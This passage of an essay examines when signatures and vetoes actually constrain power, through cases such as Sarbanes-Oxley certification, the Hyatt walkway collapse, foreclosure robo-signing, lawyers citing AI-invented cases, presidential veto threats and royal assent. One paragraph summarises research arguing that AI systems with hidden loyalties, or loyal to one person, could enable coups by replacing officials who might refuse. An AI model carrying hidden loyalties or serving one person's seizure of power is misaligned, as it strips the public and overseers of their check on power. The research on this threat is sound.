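A signer's incentive to check depends heavily on whether the penalty is the same if she checked as if she did not. Many laws excuse a signer who made reasonable inquiries. If she would catch no defects without checking, a $200 check under such a law protects her from an expected penalty of $500, even if it catches only one defect in fifty. She will check, but mainly to have a completed checklist in the file. A law that punishes only signers who *knew* of a defect gives her no financial reason to check, because she pays no penalty for a defect she never found.

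People also check because they take pride in their work or worry about whoever might get hurt. That matters most when checking is cheap.

### Chief executives and their accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Executives at such companies had often claimed not to know what was in their own accounts. Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify every annual and quarterly report. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 7241*, each must state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that would make it misleading. They also certify that the accounts fairly present the company's finances, that they are responsible for its *internal controls* (the procedures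 meant to prevent and detect errors and fraud), and that they have evaluated these controls and told the auditors about any serious weakness.

Section 906 attaches criminal penalties to a similar certification. According to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1350*, an officer who knowingly certifies a report that does not comply faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

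The statement about controls removes much of the incentive to stay ignorant that the words "based on the officer's knowledge" might otherwise create. A chief executive cannot check a million ledger entries, but she can find out whether anyone does, and she has to vouch for a system designed to bring bad news to her. The company pays for the checking while she personally faces the penalty, so c is close to zero for her. It is higher for the benefits officer, because checking uses time she needs to meet her own quota.

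Many companies responded with chains of *sub-certification*, which the Act does not require. An accountant at a factory signs a statement for the divisional controller, who signs one for the finance chief. A good chain includes someone who has seen the invoices and can spot a false one. But every signer can also rely on the signature below, as the surveillance court relied on FBI agents and supervisors who had signed for incomplete files. The chief executive receives signed statements from her subordinates, which may be more useful for her defence than for finding errors.

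In June 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts, most of them by 14 August. Two studies examined whether investors valued these signatures. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no detectable reaction in share prices or trading. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that share prices rose when their chief executives signed, especially at banks whose finances outsiders found hard to judge.

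These results reflect what investors believed, and a flat share price could mean only that they had expected the executives to sign. Companies' disclosures are better evidence of whether executives checked. Ge and McVay (2005) found 261 companies that reported at least one material weakness in their controls between August 2002 and November 2004, before the Act's separate requirement for a full audit of controls took effect. Few companies had been required to report such weaknesses before. The certifications probably made some executives look for problems, or at least admit the ones they knew about, but the reports don't show how many weaknesses went undetected.

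There have been few prosecutions under the Act. Richard Scrushy, who ran the Alabama hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under it. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and implicated him, and one, Weston Smith, admitted falsely certifying the accounts. Scrushy said that his subordinates had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. In 2009 a state judge, who did not need proof beyond reasonable doubt, ordered him to pay HealthSouth about $2.9 billion in a suit that shareholders brought on the company's behalf.

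The SEC alleged that senior officers at HealthSouth became worried in mid-2002 about the certification due that August, and that Scrushy then agreed to stop inflating future earnings. They still signed false accounts, but if the allegation is right, the prospect of signing had changed the plans of people who already knew about the fraud and had nothing to check.

Prosecutors have brought few cases of false certification since, usually alongside fraud charges that did not depend on the certification. This could be because executives are careful or because it is hard to prove what they knew. Another provision of the Act does not require proof of knowledge. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive and finance chief repay bonuses, even if the misconduct was someone else's. Maynard Jenkins, former head of the car-parts chain CSK Auto, agreed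 in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. The risk of losing money this way gives executives a reason to look for fraud, even if nobody could prove they knew about it.

### The engineer's seal

American states require a licensed engineer to sign and seal the plans for most large structures. The engineer must have been in *responsible charge* of the work, meaning she directly controlled and personally supervised it. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to sign plans not prepared under their direction and control. These rules target "plan stamping", in which an engineer takes a fee to seal plans drawn without her, and so bears a risk she knows little about. They keep d high by restricting signing to engineers close enough to the work to know its weak points.

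On 17 July 1981, two walkways collapsed during a dance in the atrium of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring more than 200. The second-floor walkway had hung directly beneath the fourth-floor one. In the original design, both hung from the same long steel rods, which ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, so the nuts under the upper walkway's beams had to support only that walkway.

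Such long threaded rods were awkward to make and install, so the steel fabricator replaced each with two shorter ones in its drawings. One ran from the ceiling to the upper walkway and the other from the upper walkway to the lower. This meant the lower walkway hung from the upper one, and the nuts under the upper beams had to carry both, twice the original load. Federal investigators found that the original connection would have held only about 60 per cent of the load required by the city's building code. The changed one could barely hold the walkways even with no one on them.

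The fabricator sent its drawings to the engineering firm G.C.E. International in February 1979, and the firm returned them ten days later with its stamp of approval. A technician there had noticed the extra rods and asked the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, about them. Duncan said the change was acceptable, but nobody calculated whether the connection was strong enough.

The engineers had the skill, the drawings and the authority to refuse, and a short calculation would have exposed the danger. They also stood to lose their careers. In terms of the inequality, d and L were high and c was low, so checking should have been well worth the effort. They seem to have underestimated q, the chance of a defect. A signer acts on her own estimate of that chance, and Duncan apparently saw a routine change. The engineers also argued that custom left the design of such connections to the fabricator, while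 the fabricator treated their stamp as approval of the design, so neither checked the connection.

Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of Duncan and of Jack Gillum, the engineer of record, whose seal was on the building's structural plans. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. It rejected the argument about custom and held that an engineer who seals plans cannot hand responsibility for them to a fabricator.

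The collapse shows that even a well-designed signature requirement can fail, but not how often engineers' seals work. Most buildings stay standing partly because of building codes, safety margins and city inspectors.

### Foreclosure affidavits by the thousand

In about half of American states, a lender must go to court to take a house from a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender usually files an *affidavit*, a sworn written statement, in which an employee confirms from personal knowledge of the records how much the borrower owes. If the borrower does not contest it, the judge can rule without a trial.

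After the housing crash of 2008, mortgage companies needed these affidavits in enormous numbers. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a small team at GMAC Mortgage in Pennsylvania, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute in full-time work, the same pace as the benefits officer. He said he did not read most of what he signed or check the figures against the loan files. The documents stated that he had sworn to them before a notary, but he said no notary was present. Reporters named the practice *robo-signing*. At DocX, a company in Georgia that prepared mortgage documents, temporary staff signed in one another's names. Many signed as Linda Green, an employee whose name was reportedly used because it was short.

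Stephan could have found many errors by opening the loan file, so d was not the problem. But checking each document for ten minutes would have required ten people like him, and his employer expected almost nobody to find out that he wasn't checking. Few borrowers defended their cases. His practice became widely known in 2010 because Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer working as a volunteer, questioned him under oath for a woman in rural Maine whose house GMAC was trying to take. A Florida court had already sanctioned GMAC over similar affidavits in 2006, but the company had continued the practice.

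Perjury was a crime throughout this period, but the threat of prison did little because L depends on the chance of exposure as well as on the sentence. After the practice was exposed, GMAC's parent and four large banks agreed in 2012 to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Lorraine Brown, the president of DocX, went to prison for five years.

It is unclear how many families wrongly lost their homes. Most borrowers in foreclosure had fallen behind, so a figure could be correct even when the signer falsely claimed to have checked the records. Regulators ordered a loan-by-loan review but in 2013 replaced most of it with cash payments, so nobody established the error rate.

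### Lawyers who sign for invented cases

A lawyer who signs a paper filed in an American federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law. Since 2022 many lawyers have drafted such papers with chatbots, which sometimes invent court decisions or quotations (*hallucinations*). A lawyer can check whether a case exists in a few minutes in a legal database and will almost always get the right answer, so certification should be more likely to work here than where errors are harder to check.

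The first well-known failure was *Mata v. Avianca*, a claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers relied on at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he had expected the publicity to teach other lawyers not to repeat the mistake.

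The database kept growing after Willison wrote in May 2025, from 116 cases worldwide at that time to 1,455 by the middle of May 2026. By October 2026 it had reached 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from that year (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*). A separate British list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases the same month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

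Many of these people had no lawyer and no licence to lose. The figures for American lawyers are more relevant to certification. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted them in the database on 12 October 2026:

| Year | US cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

Sanctions have not stopped the growth, but it is much harder to tell whether they have slowed it. Lawyers use AI far more than they did in 2023, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 54 per cent of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI at work for at least one purpose. If AI-assisted filings grew faster than reported failures, the average lawyer using AI might be more careful now than in 2023. The database cannot show whether this is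 so, because it does not count filings without problems. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the database includes only people who were caught and whose court reported it.

In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text. The court declined because it believed existing rules were enough to deter misconduct. Elrod (2026) recounts this decision in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* and concedes that the problem is getting worse. In that case, an appeal against sanctions for careless litigation, the lawyer's brief contained 16 invented quotations, and the court fined her $2,500. Rodriguez, who reviewed 50 federal cases under Rule 11, concludes that the present sanctions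 have failed to deter misconduct.

### Why the fines do not tip the balance

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a lawyer who could otherwise earn $300 an hour needs two hours to check the citations in a brief. If the unchecked brief has a one in five chance of containing an invented case, and a check would have a 95% chance of finding it (d = 0.95), checking pays only if L exceeds about $3,200.

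In Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers ended in an order to pay money, and the median sum was $3,000. Even if courts noticed every invented case, a lawyer who cited one without checking would face an expected penalty of only about $800 (27 per cent of $3,000). A few much larger orders, up to $110,204, raise that figure, but many fakes must go unnoticed, which lowers it.

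Money is only part of L. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases, and a lawyer with a reputation for inventing law may lose clients. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined each of them $2,500. According to the law firm Steptoe, the judges wrote that a competent lawyer who uses AI "must also read and reason". For most lawyers, avoiding a suspension would justify many afternoons of checking. Those who sign without checking may, like the engineers in Kansas City, think there are no errors to find.

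That explanation doesn't cover lawyers who carry on after a warning. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a case in which more than half of the invented citations came after the party knew of the problem. In another New York case, a lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. A brief bearing his typed signature still contained the words "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The judge sanctioned him and restricted further filings, but invented citations kept appearing, including in a response to a request for more sanctions, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out*.

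Rule 11 also makes some penalties easy to escape. If an opponent finds an invented authority and asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing without penalty. If the judge finds it, some courts require proof of bad faith before punishing the lawyer. Rodriguez proposes abolishing both protections for invented authorities, which would raise L without increasing the fines. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) objects more generally that sanctions come after the event and fall unevenly.

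Courts have begun to give opposing lawyers a reason to check citations. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, partly because its lawyers had not noticed the fakes, ABA Journal reports. In October 2026 a New York judge awarded $38,877.59 to an attorney who had reported fakes, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The lawyer at fault had cited 60 cases in one brief, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked it himself. The judge also entered judgment against his client, even though the client had not signed anything.

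Those three rounds of review took the lawyer little effort and evidently caught little. A second, different AI system might do better. Demir tested models on 5,314 questions about which ruling a court was citing, and removed the right answer from 1,670 of them. Ordinary chatbots still chose a wrong ruling in 38 to 86 per cent of those cases. Demir roughly halved a chatbot's wrong citations by accepting its answer only when a second kind of model, built to estimate probabilities, agreed. That would make a first check easier, but a human would still have to find the other half of the errors.

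The errors are also becoming harder to find. In 933 of the matters in Charlotin's database, someone cited a real case for a point it does not support. A lawyer who only confirms that the case exists will miss this. To catch it, she has to read the case, which takes longer and requires more judgement. So c rises and d falls for the quick check that many lawyers have only just learned to do.

A new declaration would do little about this. Florida amended its court rules in May 2026 so that filings must verify that the cited authorities exist and are accurately cited, and Demir notes similar proposals in California and Texas. Lawyers already certify much the same thing under existing rules, so the new wording mainly helps by reminding those who had not thought of the risk. The law librarian Shay Elbaum suggests that anyone citing an unpublished case attach a copy, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's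 *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). A lawyer who has to find the document will almost certainly discover if it does not exist. The lawyers in *Mata* did produce copies of nonexistent cases, but a judge could ask for a link to an official database instead.

Some signers have almost no opportunity to check what they sign. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge spared the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Federal courts often require lawyers from other states to work with a local one, who may see a brief only hours before the deadline. Punishing such a lawyer would barely change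 what she could find in that time, though it might make her insist on receiving the next brief earlier.

Judges also sign documents, but Rule 11 does not apply to them. Rodriguez describes a Georgia divorce case in which the husband's lawyer drafted an order citing non-existent cases and the trial judge issued it. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took a case away from a Mississippi federal judge whose order contained an invented precedent and quoted people who did not exist. The judge's court said that a law clerk had used an AI tool.

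### Does signing first make people honest?

These penalties all work through fear. A famous study seemed to offer a simpler way to encourage honesty. In 2012, Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people were more honest on a form if they signed a declaration at the top, before filling it in, rather than at the bottom. They proposed that signing first reminded people of their own moral standards. In two laboratory experiments, participants who signed first cheated less when reporting their earnings from a puzzle. In a third study, of more than 13,000 car insurance policies, customers who signed first reported driving about 10 per cent more miles, although a higher mileage could raise their premiums.

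In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues published six new experiments, including a close repetition, with 1,235 people, of a laboratory study. Signing first made no difference. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had very different mileages before the experiment began, which random assignment should have prevented.

The next year three researchers who write the blog Data Colada examined the insurance data and concluded that someone had fabricated it. Most real drivers cover typical distances, and few drive very far. In this file, customers were about as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied inventing it. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021, and in 2023 the bloggers also alleged tampering in one of the laboratory experiments.

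Moving the signature box is therefore not a proven way to make people honest. Even if the original result had been sound, it concerned people reporting things they already knew, such as roughly how far they had driven. However honest the benefits officer is, she won't know that the software has misread a payslip unless she opens the file.

### What makes a signer look

The size of the maximum penalty explains very little of the difference between these signatures. Robo-signers risked prison for perjury, and executives risk up to 20 years. The conditions under which they sign vary much more:

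| Signature | Can the signer find a defect? | Who pays for the check? | Who might expose a false signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive's certification | Some, through staff and controls | The company | Auditors, employees, regulators |
| Engineer's seal | Yes, if she directed the work | Her firm | Inspectors, or a collapse |
| Foreclosure affidavit | Often, from the loan file | The lender, which sets the pace | A borrower who contests the case |
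| Lawyer's signature | Easily, if a case is invented; less easily, if it is misused | The lawyer or the client | The opponent or the judge |

A signature is most likely to make the signer check when she has the time and resources to find a defect, and when someone she doesn't control is likely to discover that she didn't look. The executives come closest to meeting both conditions, because they have staff to do the checking and the company pays. The foreclosure affidavits were furthest from meeting them, because the employer controlled how much time signers had and most borrowers did not object. Lawyers can check for invented cases easily and reliably, but their chance of being exposed is uncertain and many seem to underestimate it. Paying opponents who report fakes may do more to make lawyers check than doubling a fine that few expect to receive.

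The responsible-charge rule, which requires the signer to have directed the work, addresses a different failure. When signers who cannot find defects face a large penalty, honest ones refuse to sign, and the work goes to those who are willing to gamble or have little to lose. The rule excludes these people before any penalty arises. It still depends on the signer believing that a defect is possible, which is one reason to plant known errors where that is safe.

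In the benefits officer's case, one refusal in twenty is wrong. If a 20-minute review would catch 80 per cent of wrong refusals, checking is worth her time only if each one she passes costs her, on average, more than 500 minutes' wages, a little over a day's pay. If only four claimants in 21 complain and every complaint is traced to her, the penalty for each traced error would have to exceed about six days' pay. An agency could impose that penalty, but it would also have to give her the 20 minutes. With one minute a file, she would catch almost no errors in claims that depend on a medical report, so even a penalty of a year's salary would not change which refusals she signs.

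## Whether a veto that is never used still limits power

Penalties can make a signature matter by changing how the signer behaves. A power to refuse can also change what other people send her. If a minister drops a plan because he expects the benefits officer to reject it, her veto has limited his power, even if she has approved everything she received.

In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the *rule of anticipated reactions*, and he later returned to it in *Man and His Government*. One of his examples was the British Foreign Office. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official there, said in private that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich argued that the public had more influence than this suggests. Officials discussed nearly every day how Parliament and the public would react to a move, and they avoided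 the moves that would have caused trouble, so they seldom had to reverse a policy.

The rule is easy to abuse, because any body that approves everything can claim that people are careful about what they send it. Friedrich's own version offers some protection, because he inferred influence from at least one occasion when somebody had made the decision-makers back down, as the public had over Venezuela. An official who has never refused anything or caused anyone to change a plan has no such occasion to cite.

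### A veto on a line

*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) sets out the standard model of this kind of power, which goes back to Romer and Rosenthal (1978). Each possible policy is a point on a line, with the present policy at 0. A proposer wants 10 and a signer wants 3, and each likes a policy less the further it lies from their preferred point. The proposer makes one offer, which the signer can accept or refuse but not amend. If she refuses, policy stays at 0.

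Suppose policies are points on a line, with the present policy at 0. The signer wants 3 and the proposer wants 10. The signer will accept anything up to 6, because 6 is no further from 3 than the present policy is. A proposer who knows this offers 6, and she signs. She signs every time, as a rubber stamp would, but without her veto the policy would be 10. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the frequency of vetoes is no evidence of how much power a veto gives.

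The signer gains nothing here, because 6 is as far from 3 as 0 is. The gain goes to people whom a move to 10 would have hurt.

Refusing may also cost her something, such as a promotion. If the cost is k, measured in the same units, she will accept any policy up to 6 + k. At k = 2 she signs 8, although she would rather have kept the present policy. At k = 4 she signs 10, and her veto constrains nothing. More generally, a signer who wants some point p between 0 and 10 will accept anything up to 2p + k, so she limits this proposer only if

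2p + k < 10

A signer who wants 5 therefore has no effect, even if she can refuse without penalty, because the proposer's favourite policy is already acceptable to her. Her veto limits him only if her aims differ enough from his that she would find his favourite policy unacceptable, and she can bear the consequences of refusing.

She must also be hard to replace. If the proposer replaces her with someone who wants 5, he gets 10 instead of 6. He will do so if he loses less than those 4 units by removing her.

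So far, the signer in the model can see the proposal. If she cannot see it and trusts the proposer, he sends 10 and she signs it. If she is suspicious, she will guess that he has sent 10 and refuse, as long as the burden of refusing is less than 4. But she will then also refuse an unseen proposal of 3, which both of them would prefer to no change. Because she can only approve or refuse all unseen proposals alike, she cannot hold the proposer to 6.

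Reading some of the proposals helps only if she reads enough of them. Suppose she reads a random share s, refuses any of those that go beyond 6, and signs the rest unread. A proposer who sends 10 loses all 10 units whenever she reads the proposal, an average loss of 10s. If he sends 6 instead, he gives up 4 units every time, so he will keep to 6 only if she reads more than 40 per cent. A smaller share is enough if he is also punished when she catches him. If a benefits officer opens seven files in 420, the punishment would have to be at least 23 times as bad for the proposer as losing the proposal.

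Refusals occur in the model once the proposer is unsure what the signer wants. Suppose he thinks she wants either 3 or 6. A signer who wants 6 would accept 10, but a stricter one who wants 3 would refuse it. He will propose 10 if he puts the chance that she is strict below 40 per cent, and sometimes she will be strict and refuse. Cameron and McCarty show that when he can make another offer, she may even refuse a proposal she prefers to the present policy, because seeming strict will get her a better offer next time. An occasional refusal can therefore help a veto keep its influence, since a signer who has never refused gives the proposer little reason to think she is strict.

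### Threatened bills in Congress

American presidents come close to meeting all of these conditions. They have staff to read bills, they serve fixed terms, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress overrode 104 of the 1,448 regular vetoes between 1789 and 1992, or 7 per cent, according to McCarty and Poole.

Presidents often announce in advance that they will veto a bill, so researchers can see what Congress does when it expects a refusal. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, studied 443 bills of some importance that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of them. Congress then met all of the president's objections on 10 of those bills, some on 63 and none on 33.

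In this sample, presidents vetoed all 33 of the threatened bills that Congress had left unchanged and signed 37 of the other 73. The researchers had included every veto of an important bill but only a sample of the bills that presidents signed, so the raw counts overstate how common vetoes were. After correcting for this, they estimated that about 53 per cent of threatened bills ended with a partial concession and a signature.

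The data also fit the condition about different aims. Presidents had threatened to veto 5 of the 132 bills they signed when their own party controlled Congress, and 32 of the 149 they signed when it did not.

This is good evidence that a veto can change a bill without being used on it, although some of the concessions may not have been real. Members of Congress might have put a provision into a bill to trade it away, or changed the bill for reasons unrelated to the president. The study also provides little evidence about the 244 bills that presidents signed without making a threat. Congress may have drafted many of them with the president's limits in mind, in which case the veto influenced them without even a threat. Or the president may simply have liked them.

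The researchers left out bills that never passed, which may be where a threat has its greatest effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* notes that the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto may deter Congress from passing a bill the president opposes. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* reports that more than three-quarters of 844 threatened bills failed between 1985 and 2016. But 58 per cent of unthreatened bills that passed one chamber also failed, and presidents tend to threaten contentious bills, which would have been harder to pass anyway.

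Presidents also use the veto. When the opposing party controlled Congress, they vetoed about 20 per cent of landmark bills, and Congress made concessions in 80 per cent of the vetoed bills that it passed again, according to adambrown.info's *Cameron*, a summary of Cameron's book on the subject. Congress believes veto threats partly because presidents carry them out. Congress also provokes some vetoes deliberately rather than by misjudgement. Gilmour finds that it often passes a bill knowing that the president will reject it, so that voters will blame him.

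### Royal assent

No British monarch has refused to sign a bill since 1708, when Queen Anne, on her ministers' advice, rejected one that would have armed a militia in Scotland. A French fleet was heading there, and ministers feared the militia might side with it.

The unused veto still had force almost a century later. In 1801 the prime minister, William Pitt, wanted to let Catholics sit in Parliament. George III thought that agreeing would break his coronation oath and made his opposition widely known. Pitt resigned, and no bill reached the king. In 1829 George IV objected to a similar measure. The Duke of Wellington's government offered to resign, and the king gave way the same day when he realised that nobody else could form a government. Neither king refused a bill, so a count of refusals would show no difference between them, even though George III stopped the policy and George IV did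 not.

Vetoing a bill has since become riskier for the monarch. Walter Bagehot wrote in 1867 that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her. A king who blocked an ordinary bill today would probably lose the power to do so and might lose the throne. Ministers know this, so they have little reason to draft bills around his opinions.

Ministers may have had more reason to consider the monarch's interests at an earlier stage. Parliament needs the Crown's consent to pass a bill that affects royal powers or property, and the palace sees such bills in advance. The Guardian reported in 2021 that the Queen's lawyer had pressed ministers in 1973 to change a bill that might have revealed her private shareholdings. Buckingham Palace said that her part in the process was purely formal. If the newspaper was right, a latent veto influenced the bill, but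 it protected the monarch's privacy rather than the public, because a veto moves policy towards what its holder wants.

King Baudouin of Belgium understood what he was asked to sign and could refuse without losing his throne. In 1990 he told his prime minister that his conscience would not let him sign a law permitting abortion. The ministers declared him unable to reign, which under the constitution allowed them to exercise his powers, and signed the law themselves. Parliament restored him within two days. His refusal did not stop the law because his ministers could replace him temporarily.

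### Officials who refused to sign

Officials are usually easier to replace than kings, but replacing them can do political damage. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. The two refusals delayed the order by a few hours. But the public took them as a sign that something was badly wrong, and within two weeks the outcry had forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor.

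In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify that a secret surveillance programme was lawful. Under the programme, the National Security Agency collected communications data without court orders. President George W. Bush renewed it about every 45 days, each time with the attorney general's signature as certification. The attorney general was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, would not sign because the department's lawyers had concluded that part of the programme had no legal basis. Bush renewed it the next day with the White House counsel's signature instead.

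Comey's refusal lasted a day as a formal veto. Bush changed his mind because he faced the prospect that Comey, the director of the FBI and several other senior officials would resign. He agreed to alter the programme, and the government stopped collecting internet data in bulk later that month. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved a restricted version in July, so the refusal did more to change the programme's legal basis than to end the surveillance.

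The department had already certified the same programme for more than two years. For much of that time, a single lawyer gave it legal advice, because the White House let hardly anyone else know the details. The department's aims and formal powers were much the same in 2002 as in 2004, but it objected once new lawyers were allowed to examine what the attorney general was signing.

### Two keys for a missile

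In an American underground launch centre, two officers must act together to fire a nuclear missile, so each has a veto over the other. The conditions in the model favour this veto. A sane officer's aims differ enormously from those of a colleague who wants to start a war alone, both officers can see whether an order has arrived, and the regulations support the one who refuses. There is no publicly known case of an American crew member attempting a launch without orders. That may be because the rule deterred someone or because nobody ever wanted to try.

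The two-key rule is a strong check on a rogue officer but a very weak one on a president, who can order a launch without anyone else's approval. The crew checks that the order is authentic but does not judge whether it is wise. If one crew refuses, others can launch the same missiles. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for missile duty, asked how he could be sure that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

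### When rulers needed many people

An older argument holds that people without a formal veto can also limit power. David Hume observed in 1741 that even a tyrant who rules by force needs the goodwill of his soldiers. Anyone who governs depends on thousands of people to guard buildings, collect taxes and process forms, and each of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

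*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this limit on power. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need people who might refuse. The main risks it describes are AI systems built to be loyal to one person, systems with loyalties that their makers have hidden, and a small group gaining sole access to the most powerful systems.

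The same change happens in a mild form at the welfare office. At 20 minutes a claim, twenty officers would be needed to decide 420 refusals in a day. With the software, one officer signs them all. Suppose a minister orders the office to cut off every claimant in one town, and each officer independently has a 10 per cent chance of disobeying. The chance that at least one disobeys is about 88 per cent with twenty officers and 10 per cent with one.

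If one of twenty officers refused, she would hold up only a twentieth of the letters, and a manager could give her files to somebody else. But other officers might follow her example, and all twenty would know about the order. By automating the work, the office has lost most of the people who could have refused the order or witnessed it.

History gives reasons not to rely too heavily on this brake. Large bureaucracies have carried out terrible orders with few refusals, so the 10 per cent could be far too high, and people who work together do not decide independently. When many officials do refuse to cooperate, they can block a reform as well as an atrocity. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, many officials in the American South obstructed the ruling for years.

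Requiring one human signature does little to restore the limit on a minister's power, because the minister has to persuade, deceive or replace only one person. A benefits officer with one minute per file is easy to deceive, and the minister can replace her the same day if she objects. Comey's refusal mattered because others were ready to resign with him, but the benefits officer works alone.

### What a blind signer can still stop

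Even so, a weak veto may prevent the worst abuses. In the model, a signer with k = 4 has no effect on a proposer who wants 10, but one who wants 30 still has to stop at 10. An official who would never risk her job over a doubtful refusal might risk it to refuse an order to starve a town. The public is also more likely to support her in such a case, which makes refusing less risky. Similarly, a king who could not block a tax bill might survive blocking a bill that abolished elections.

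This is a serious argument for keeping a signer who catches no ordinary errors, but it works only for abuses she can recognise without reading the files. If all 420 letters carried the name of the same town, she would probably notice. If the minister had the software apply a stricter rule to the town's 600 claimants over 60 working days, she would see ten extra refusals a day, scattered among hundreds of others. A minister who understood this would choose the slower method, so her veto would change his method without protecting anyone.

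The agency could make the slower method harder to hide by showing the officer each morning how refusals in each town compare with the previous year's. She would also need some protection against being replaced. If she declines to sign a batch, the law could bar the agency from giving it to another signer until an outside body, such as an ombudsman, has seen her objection. This rule would bring her objection to outside attention, as the newspapers did with Richardson's refusal.

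An auditor could test whether such a veto still limits power by planting a day's refusals, all from one town. If the officer signed all 420, no minister would have reason to worry about what she might refuse to sign.

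## Legislatures that approve everything

China's National People's Congress has nearly 3,000 delegates and has never voted down a proposal, according to The China Project's *Xi Jinping is gaining support from Party elites, the numbers say* (2021). Under the constitution, it is the highest organ of state power and can reject laws and remove the president. In practice, the Communist Party controls who can become a delegate, and its leaders settle policy before the delegates arrive in Beijing.

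A veto can limit power even when it goes unused, if its holder could safely use it. These delegates owe their seats to the people whose proposals they vote on, so their veto is probably weak. Yet such assemblies are common. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) reports that most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one party, and that the share with a legislature fell below 60 per cent only in the mid-1970s. It is puzzling that rulers who need nobody's consent keep an assembly, since it costs money and gives potential opponents a place to meet.

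### Buying off rivals

Gandhi and Przeworski (2007), in *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats*, argue that rulers use legislatures to win over people outside their own circle. A dictator needs bankers to lend, farmers to grow food and scientists to do research, and he fears that some of them will rebel. He can pay them privately or offer them changes in policy, which require laws and therefore bargaining. In a legislature he can choose who takes part, hear demands without having to treat them as rebellion, and publish the result as law. King Hussein of Jordan, for example, gave the Muslim Brotherhood influence over education and social policy in return for its cooperation.

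This kind of bargaining can occur even when a legislature's approval rate is very high. Gandhi and Przeworski cite a finding that autocrats get more than 96 per cent of their initiatives through the legislature, but point out that this figure does not reflect changes that groups obtain before the vote.

They tested the theory on 139 countries between 1946 and 1996. They estimated the strength of each ruler's opponents from signs such as the parties he had inherited and how often the regime had changed leaders before him. From this they predicted whether he needed no parties, one party or several in the legislature to contain those opponents, and compared the prediction with the number he had allowed. Among rulers who had left office alive, those with at least as many parties as predicted had lasted 8.38 years on average, compared with 3.30 years for those with fewer.

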